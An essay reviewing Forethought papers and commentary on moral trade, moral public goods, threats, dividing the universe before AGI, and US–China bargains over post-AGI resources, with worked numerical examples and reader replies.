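A hybrid good can at most double what each of two groups with linear values achieves, and a hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that was nearly ideal on a hundred different views. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor propose a kind of moral trade that could produce much larger gains. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Each of them benefits no matter who pays, so nobody has much reason to pay alone.

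They imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something they all value, such as civilisations of happy people. She values a galaxy of simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so without a deal she fills hers with simulations. But if all the owners agree to fill their galaxies with the shared good, she gets a million galaxies of it instead of one galaxy of simulations, which makes her a thousand times better off by her own standards.

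A second example adds ordinary needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each person's utility is √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*. Here *x* is what she spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is what she spends on simulations of herself, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good. Total spending depends on who owns the money and whether they coordinate:

| | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
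|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The footnotes to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* contain the calculation. Each extra dollar spent on simulations adds 0.025 to a person's utility, while an extra dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls below 0.025 once she has spent $400 on them. Acting alone, she gains almost nothing from a dollar spent on the shared good. But under an agreement, each dollar she contributes brings in ten billion dollars, which add 0.05 to her utility. That is more than she gets from simulations, or from basics after the first $100. The agreement in this example needs more than five billion people, because each person values a dollar of simulations five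 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good. Davidson and colleagues think ratios of a few thousand or a few million are more plausible.

But each person would do better still if everyone else paid and she did not. One remedy is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. Davidson and colleagues model a contract among 100 million people in which each signer pays $1 if at least 90 percent sign. Suppose everyone values the shared good 0.001 percent as much as her own simulations. Each person would gain $900 worth of benefit if the contract took effect, but the chance of that is only 0.001 percent, because hardly anyone expects her own signature to make the difference. If people value the shared good a hundred times more, the chance rises to 99 percent. Requiring everyone to sign removes the temptation to hold back, but then a single refusal, even an irrational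 one, voids the contract.

Davidson and colleagues therefore favour spreading power widely and keeping a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. This departs from trade as Ord described it, in which each party is free to refuse. Everyone who values the shared good enough would prefer the tax to no deal, but people who don't value it would have to pay too. Another proposal, which needs no government, relies on people treating their own choices as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in the universe, or in other universes, will choose. Anyone who reasoned this way would expect countless others to refuse if she did, so she would have no reason to free-ride. But this works only for people who accept an unusual decision theory.

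People's actual behaviour gives less reason for hope than the model does. When people learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, they rarely give away a larger share of their income. If they keep dividing their spending in fixed proportions, making the shared good cheaper will not lead them to spend more on it. They may also prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. Suppose a nationalist values her nation's benefit a hundred times as much as the global good. She gains ten times as much from a deal with a billion compatriots as from one with all ten billion people. People might also join together to fund something popular but not valuable, and Davidson and colleagues mention the excessive punishment of wrongdoers as an example.

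### What an unbreakable contract would settle

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence could make contracts "iron-clad", and that huge numbers of AI delegates could search for deals at almost no cost. Iron-clad contracts would largely solve the problem of what Ord calls factual trust, since each side could be sure that the other would keep its promises.

It would not by itself provide counterfactual trust, the confidence that the other side would not have done its part anyway. This may hardly matter in an exchange of galaxies, because the buyer knows that an owner who does not sell her galaxy normally keeps it. It matters more when people trade promises about conduct. If a minority pays the majority to treat digital minds kindly, it needs to know how the majority would have treated them without payment. A superintelligence might predict this better than a friend could, but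 people who can redesign their own minds could change how they would have behaved. Davidson and colleagues describe someone who expects a deal to fund a shared good and could alter herself so that she no longer cared about it. The organisers would then leave her out because her refusal was sincere, and the others would pay for something she had originally wanted.

### Threats

Unbreakable contracts would also make threats more credible. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit herself to mistreating huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he pays, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. In ordinary moral trade, each side compares the deal with a default that the other has not worsened on purpose. Alice worsens it for profit, like a man who starts eating meat so that someone will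 pay him to stop, but she could do far more harm.

Even a few carried-out threats could do great damage. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that such threats use up 1 percent of all resources. If bad things matter exactly as much as good ones, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources would have done and one for the harm they do instead. If bad things matter 100 times as much, the whole future is worse than nothing. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that suffering and other bad things deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things, which would make the loss 5 to 11 points. That is serious but far from ruinous, so the worst conclusions depend on a heavier weighting or many more threats.

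Threats can also do harm when nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make them, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. Existing laws punish blackmail and extortion, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that no legal system has yet ruled out every threat that would destroy value. They are not sure that all sides would accept a system that did, or that it would last. They also say that they have not studied threats closely, and that little public writing on them exists, partly because discussing threats may make them more likely.

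If people could prevent such threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade would probably achieve at least half of the best possible value unless the correct moral view is linear. If people carried out even a modest number of threats, this would be likely only on a much narrower set of views, where value has an upper limit, good things can make up for bad ones, and bad things do not weigh very heavily. They conclude that preventing threats is worth large sacrifices. They also recommend setting aside a small share of all resources for easily satisfied views, since the other views would lose very little.

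### Who gets to trade

Trade can serve the correct moral view only if somebody with power holds it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore worry about a future in which a few people control everything, because it is less likely that any of them would hold the correct view. OscarD pointed out that a small group drawn at random could also contain an unusually large share of people with good values. Concentrating power makes the result more variable, and he argued that this is bad if the first few percent of power held by people with good values matter most. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had meant to make. If the correct view is linear and its holders can gain nothing by trading, however, 10 percent of all power is worth exactly ten times as much as 1 percent, so the extra variability does no harm on average. OscarD added that people who seek power probably have worse values than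 most, which would make concentration bad in either case.

Even if power is spread widely, a majority could ban something that it cares little about but that a minority values more than anything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Someone who values only pleasure might see those laws as a ban on some of the best things money can buy. A similar ban would stop the utilitarians from building their utopia, even in galaxies that nobody else wanted.

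Some of those with most at stake could not bargain. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot organise or strike. Oppressed human groups won many of their rights by campaigning, but engineers might design digital minds that never complained and enjoyed their servitude, even if that servitude was wrong. Such beings would benefit from moral trade only if a trader cared about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse are fairly hopeful here, because a minority that cared about digital minds could pay the majority to treat them better, and the majority might have to give up very little. But the amount of protection would depend on how rich the minority was and what else it wanted to buy. People like Alice could also exploit the minority's concern by threatening the digital minds.

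### Five to ten percent

MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. Expected value is an average over possible futures, weighted by their likelihood. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent after closer analysis. An average in that range could come from a small chance of a superb future and a large chance of one that falls far short.

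The estimate is a judgement, not the output of a model. It rests mainly on the chance that some people will reach the correct moral view, want to act on it, and be able to trade with the rest. MacAskill is much more hopeful about moral trade than Ord, who doubted that it could match the gains from ordinary trade, but MacAskill has in mind a world where people have already met most of their ordinary needs. He also sets aside the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which he calls "a big caveat". The caveat matters especially for an estimate that relies on trade, because bargaining could produce such suffering, for example through threats.

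MacAskill uses the estimate to argue that improving the future deserves as much attention as ensuring humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and the future would then achieve 10 percent of the best possible value. Removing all risk to survival would add 2 percent of that value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), 36 times as much. These figures assume each problem is solved completely, and MacAskill accepts that improving the future is probably harder to make progress on.

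A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* suggested that if trade will probably miss the narrow target as well, people might do better to look for a very good future that is easier to reach and hard to lose. Elsewhere in the thread, Moorhouse says that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one could still be wildly better than the world today.

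## Dividing the future before AGI: starting shares and early deals

People can trade only what they already own. The utilitarians in the galaxy example could buy up distant galaxies only because they already owned 1 percent of everything. Anyone who hopes for moral trade in space therefore needs a view on who should own what at the start.

### Equal shares, and shares that people can sell

In a 2018 interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill sketched the simplest answer, which is to divide the universe into ten billion equal parts, one per person, and let people trade. He put each share at perhaps a thousand galaxies. He expected "a pretty good outcome" but was not sure anyone could enforce the division far into the future. He also worried that many owners might miss the correct moral view, if there is one. He hoped well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it, and if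 they did not, he would start to doubt that there was a fact of the matter.

Equal shares ignore how rich people are today, and dividing by wealth instead would give very different results. *If stars were given out today* calculates how many stars people would get if the Milky Way were divided in proportion to their wealth. Those with less than $10,000, about 40 percent of the population, would average 0.16 of a star each, and millionaires would average 400. If the whole reachable universe were divided in the same way, even the poorest group would average about 3 percent of a Milky Way each, or some 3 billion stars.

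An equal division can also become unequal if people may sell their shares. This happens in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The project offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the epilogue, everyone receives tickets worth on average a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. People who were rich before AGI can then exchange what they own on Earth for other people's galaxies and keep the galaxies permanently. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this out of the main text because it feared galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

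The case for accepting such inequality is that everybody would be rich. In the scenario, each person receives a dividend of $1.6 million a year by 2035. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander argues that people would be fine even if a few oligarchs captured everything. He reasons that because Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, the worst case is that a person would own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

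A critic of the scenario replied in July 2026 that unequal shares would affect how long people live rather than how luxuriously. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and people would need that energy to stay alive. Someone with one galaxy would have to die roughly a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand, because of what each happened to own in the decade AGI arrived. This will not persuade a person who sees little difference between two unimaginably long lives. The critic's other main argument does not depend on how much anyone values extra years. If people believe they will keep forever whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they have a reason to take reckless risks now and to fight any safety measure that delays their gains. The scenario describes a similar danger, and its epilogue gives 10 percent of resources to people who behaved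 altruistically, but the critic thinks people would find that easy to game.

The critic would rather ban all transfers of shares, or allocate only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leave each more distant shell to a later competition or civic process. A ban would rule out the galaxy swap between the utilitarians and the majority, although owners could perhaps still bargain over what each builds on her own share. Leaving the distant shells unallocated fits better with the long reflection, because most of the universe would stay unclaimed while people thought. But a reader pointed out that people could copy themselves to win the later rounds, so someone would have to decide whether a copy counts as a new person.

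Readers of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the announcement of the scenario, disagreed about how the tickets would work. One doubted that all the money on Earth could persuade more than a small minority to sell, and did not want religious fundamentalists to control large parts of the universe. Another answered that people used to fight wars over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than most other deals. A co-author of the scenario thought that by this stage people should mostly leave such questions to AIs, if the AIs were good enough at philosophy.

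All these plans assume that property survives. *On owning galaxies* dismisses the idea that shares in an AI company will one day buy galaxies as a failure to imagine what superintelligence would do. One commenter grants that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, and that an AI devoted to the good of humanity might redistribute everything. But the commenter thinks companies are more likely to build AI that follows their specifications, as today's AI does, in which case something like property could last.

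### A bargain between the United States and China

Individual shares would mean little if one country could seize everything. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse considers a deal that two countries make while neither knows which of them will be able to seize control.

Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive lead through AI. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Moorhouse assumes that both countries care about orders of magnitude, so he measures utility by the base-10 logarithm of resources. Going from 10 units to 100 is then worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Without a deal, each country's expected utility is

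½ × log₁₀(10,000) + ½ × log₁₀(1) = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

A guaranteed 100 units would be worth as much as the gamble, because log₁₀(100) is also 2. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times the amount needed to match the gamble.

The same method works for other odds. If the United States wins with probability *p*, the gamble is worth 4*p* to it and 4(1 − *p*) to China. An even split is worth log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7, to each. Both countries therefore accept an even split only if *p* is between about 8 and 92 percent. Outside that range, the likely winner would reject an even split, but both countries could still gain from a lopsided deal. If *p* is 99 percent, the United States would demand at least 91 percent of everything.

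The deal depends mainly on both countries having logarithmic values. A country with linear values would consider the even gamble worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get from an even split, so it would have no reason to sign. Whether the countries agree on the odds matters less. Even if each believed it had a 90 percent chance of winning, each would settle for about 3,981 units, and the total is large enough to give both more than that.

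Both countries gain from the bargain because they dislike risk. Two countries with identical values could gain just as much, so it is not a moral trade in Ord's sense. Moorhouse favours it partly because it would make moral trade possible later. If two powers with different values remained, they would have something to exchange, and no single ruler could impose one set of values on everybody.

### Why the bargain cannot wait

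Moorhouse compares the deal to home insurance, which has to be bought before lightning strikes the house. He calculates the two countries' combined gain by subtracting the least that each would accept from the total of 10,000 units. This surplus is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one country has a 90 percent chance of winning, and 879 when its chance is 99 percent.

Waiting reduces the surplus on average, even if one country is already ahead. For example, suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance, and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 70 or 90. The surplus is 8,409 units today but would average 7,685 next year, because a move towards certainty shrinks the surplus more than an equal move away would increase it. The leader may still be tempted to hold out for better terms, but the weaker country can offer it a larger share now, taken from the surplus they would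 expect to lose by waiting.

This conflicts with the case for the long reflection, which is that people should put off choices they cannot undo until they know what they want. Forethought has published arguments for both waiting and acting early. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to accelerate research dramatically.

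The conflict is less severe for this bargain than it first appears, because the race between the two countries, rather than moral reflection, would end their uncertainty. If both stopped short of superintelligence, as Ord would like, the outcome might remain uncertain for much longer. If one country won outright, its rulers could decide whether anybody else got to reflect. A deal that divided resources without settling their use would let both populations keep reflecting, although it would still fix each one's share.

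### Bets on wealth and on ethics

Forethought describes two other kinds of early deal, mainly between individuals. One is about how rich the world will become. Suppose two people each expect to own 100 units if the world becomes rich and 10 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. One person is indifferent to risk, and the other has logarithmic utility, which makes her cautious. She agrees to give the other person 30 units if the world becomes rich, and to receive 8 if it doesn't. Before the deal, her prospects were worth as much to her as a guaranteed 31.6 units. Now they are worth as much as a guaranteed 35.5. The other person's expected holdings rise from 55 units to 66.

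People can also bet on an unsettled moral question. Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that totalism is correct, in which case resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care either way. Each has 50 units, and Ben promises Ava all of his if totalism proves correct, in return for 6 of hers if it does not. This nearly doubles the good that Ava expects to do and leaves Ben slightly richer on average. In a large market, she could increase the good she expects to do at most about tenfold, by betting everything she owns on the outcome with a 10 percent chance. An AI system that both trusted would judge the result at an agreed date.

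The conflict with reflection is unavoidable here because reflection settles the bet. Ava and Ben have to commit before they know the answer, and they must trust the judge to recognise it.

Such bets would be hard to enforce if governments gave out space resources as a windfall. People could put today's money in escrow, but it would be tiny compared with what they were about to receive. They would have to promise future income instead, and courts in common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise of income from a contract that does not yet exist. Auctions would make private bets easier, because a person could stake money now and use her winnings to buy stars later, but auctions would also favour people who were already rich.

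### Making great powers keep their word

Courts cannot hold the United States and China to a deal. Once one of them is confident that it could take nearly everything, sanctions and a damaged reputation will not deter it. A reader of Forethought's summary of the argument, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, raised the same objection, pointing to the many powerful parties in history that broke promises to weaker ones.

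Moorhouse's first remedy is for the two countries to grow in step, with each ready to retaliate if the other pulls ahead. This works only if they can observe each other, value future cooperation, and cannot win by a single act of cheating. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. But a country might be able to develop the decisive technology in secret.

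The countries could also begin with a deal covering perhaps 20 years and renegotiate later, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years. That would limit the damage from bad terms, but it would also give each side a reason to race for a stronger position before the renegotiation, when whichever side was ahead could demand more.

AI might make firmer commitments possible. Each country could hand some of its weapons to AI systems that would punish any treaty violation proportionately, including one by the country that built them. Or the two countries could build a joint military force under AI control, strong enough to enforce the treaty against either. In the past, everyone would have tried to capture such a force, but Moorhouse thinks a jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof and easy to inspect. He is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture of these methods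 could work, but he accepts that leaders may find them too strange to trust.

That hope depends on inspection methods that nobody has yet tried at this scale. According to Astral Codex Ten, the 2040 scenario estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The scenario therefore treats its own US–China agreement as temporary, and the precedents support this. The main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals lasted a few decades before the two countries let the last one lapse in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran survived barely two years, and a division of galaxies would have to last far longer than any of these agreements.

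Distance makes enforcement harder still. In an example from Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Earl on Earth agrees to create blissful minds if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. The paper proposes putting a superintelligent guardian on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system. Each guardian would keep overwhelming power in its new colony, protect property, enforce contracts that people had asked it to enforce, and prevent astronomical suffering. The paper admits that this is itself a lock-in, and that a flaw shared by all the guardians could endanger every colony. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only a narrow code, which it says people should settle after careful reflection.

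### Deals people would regret

A deal could be a mistake even if everyone kept it. Societies stop children from signing long-term employment contracts because children may not understand what they are giving up, and adults may not understand the value of a galaxy any better. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and sold theirs almost at once for very little, which left a small group of insiders in control. After AGI, a person who made a similar mistake might not be able to earn the money back by working.

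Moorhouse suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they sign it, and capping how much they can stake at, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim. A deal could also let an agreed future AI model cancel it if the terms were foolish given what people knew at the time. But it is hard to tell a foolish bet from an unlucky one, and the loser will have an incentive to call the bet foolish. If the model cancels deals too readily, nobody can rely on them as insurance. The cap looks more dependable, because it limits losses without requiring anyone to judge what the parties should have known.

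Replying to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), Moorhouse's post about the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests going further than a cancellation clause. If people trust wiser successors to cancel a bad deal, they could agree now only on general principles of exchange and let those successors work out the terms. He suspects that wise deals would look quite different from any in the paper. Agreeing only on principles would ease the conflict with reflection, but a country that had pulled ahead in the meantime could insist on its own reading of them.

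### Two blocs or one superintelligence

OscarD, in another reply to Moorhouse, objects to dividing the universe between two powers at all. Moorhouse hopes the two would compete in healthy ways and trade, but OscarD fears war, threats and a wasteful race to use up resources. He would prefer the two countries to build one superintelligence together and give each side's values some weight in its decisions. He thinks moral trade would be easier inside a single agent that is uncertain about ethics than between two rivals, and that the single agent would not need an outsider to enforce the deal.

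In a more ambitious version, the countries would agree only on a few moral principles or a process of reflection, train the system on both Western and Chinese texts, and let it decide how to act. Each government presumably believes its own values are right, so each would expect the system to adopt them, which makes the deal more attractive to both. But they cannot both be right, and a government that saw its values losing influence during training would have a strong reason to pull out before the system took control. If the system turned out badly, there would be no second power to limit the damage.

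Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought that if the two countries were willing to cooperate this closely, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe. After that, they could decide what it should do.
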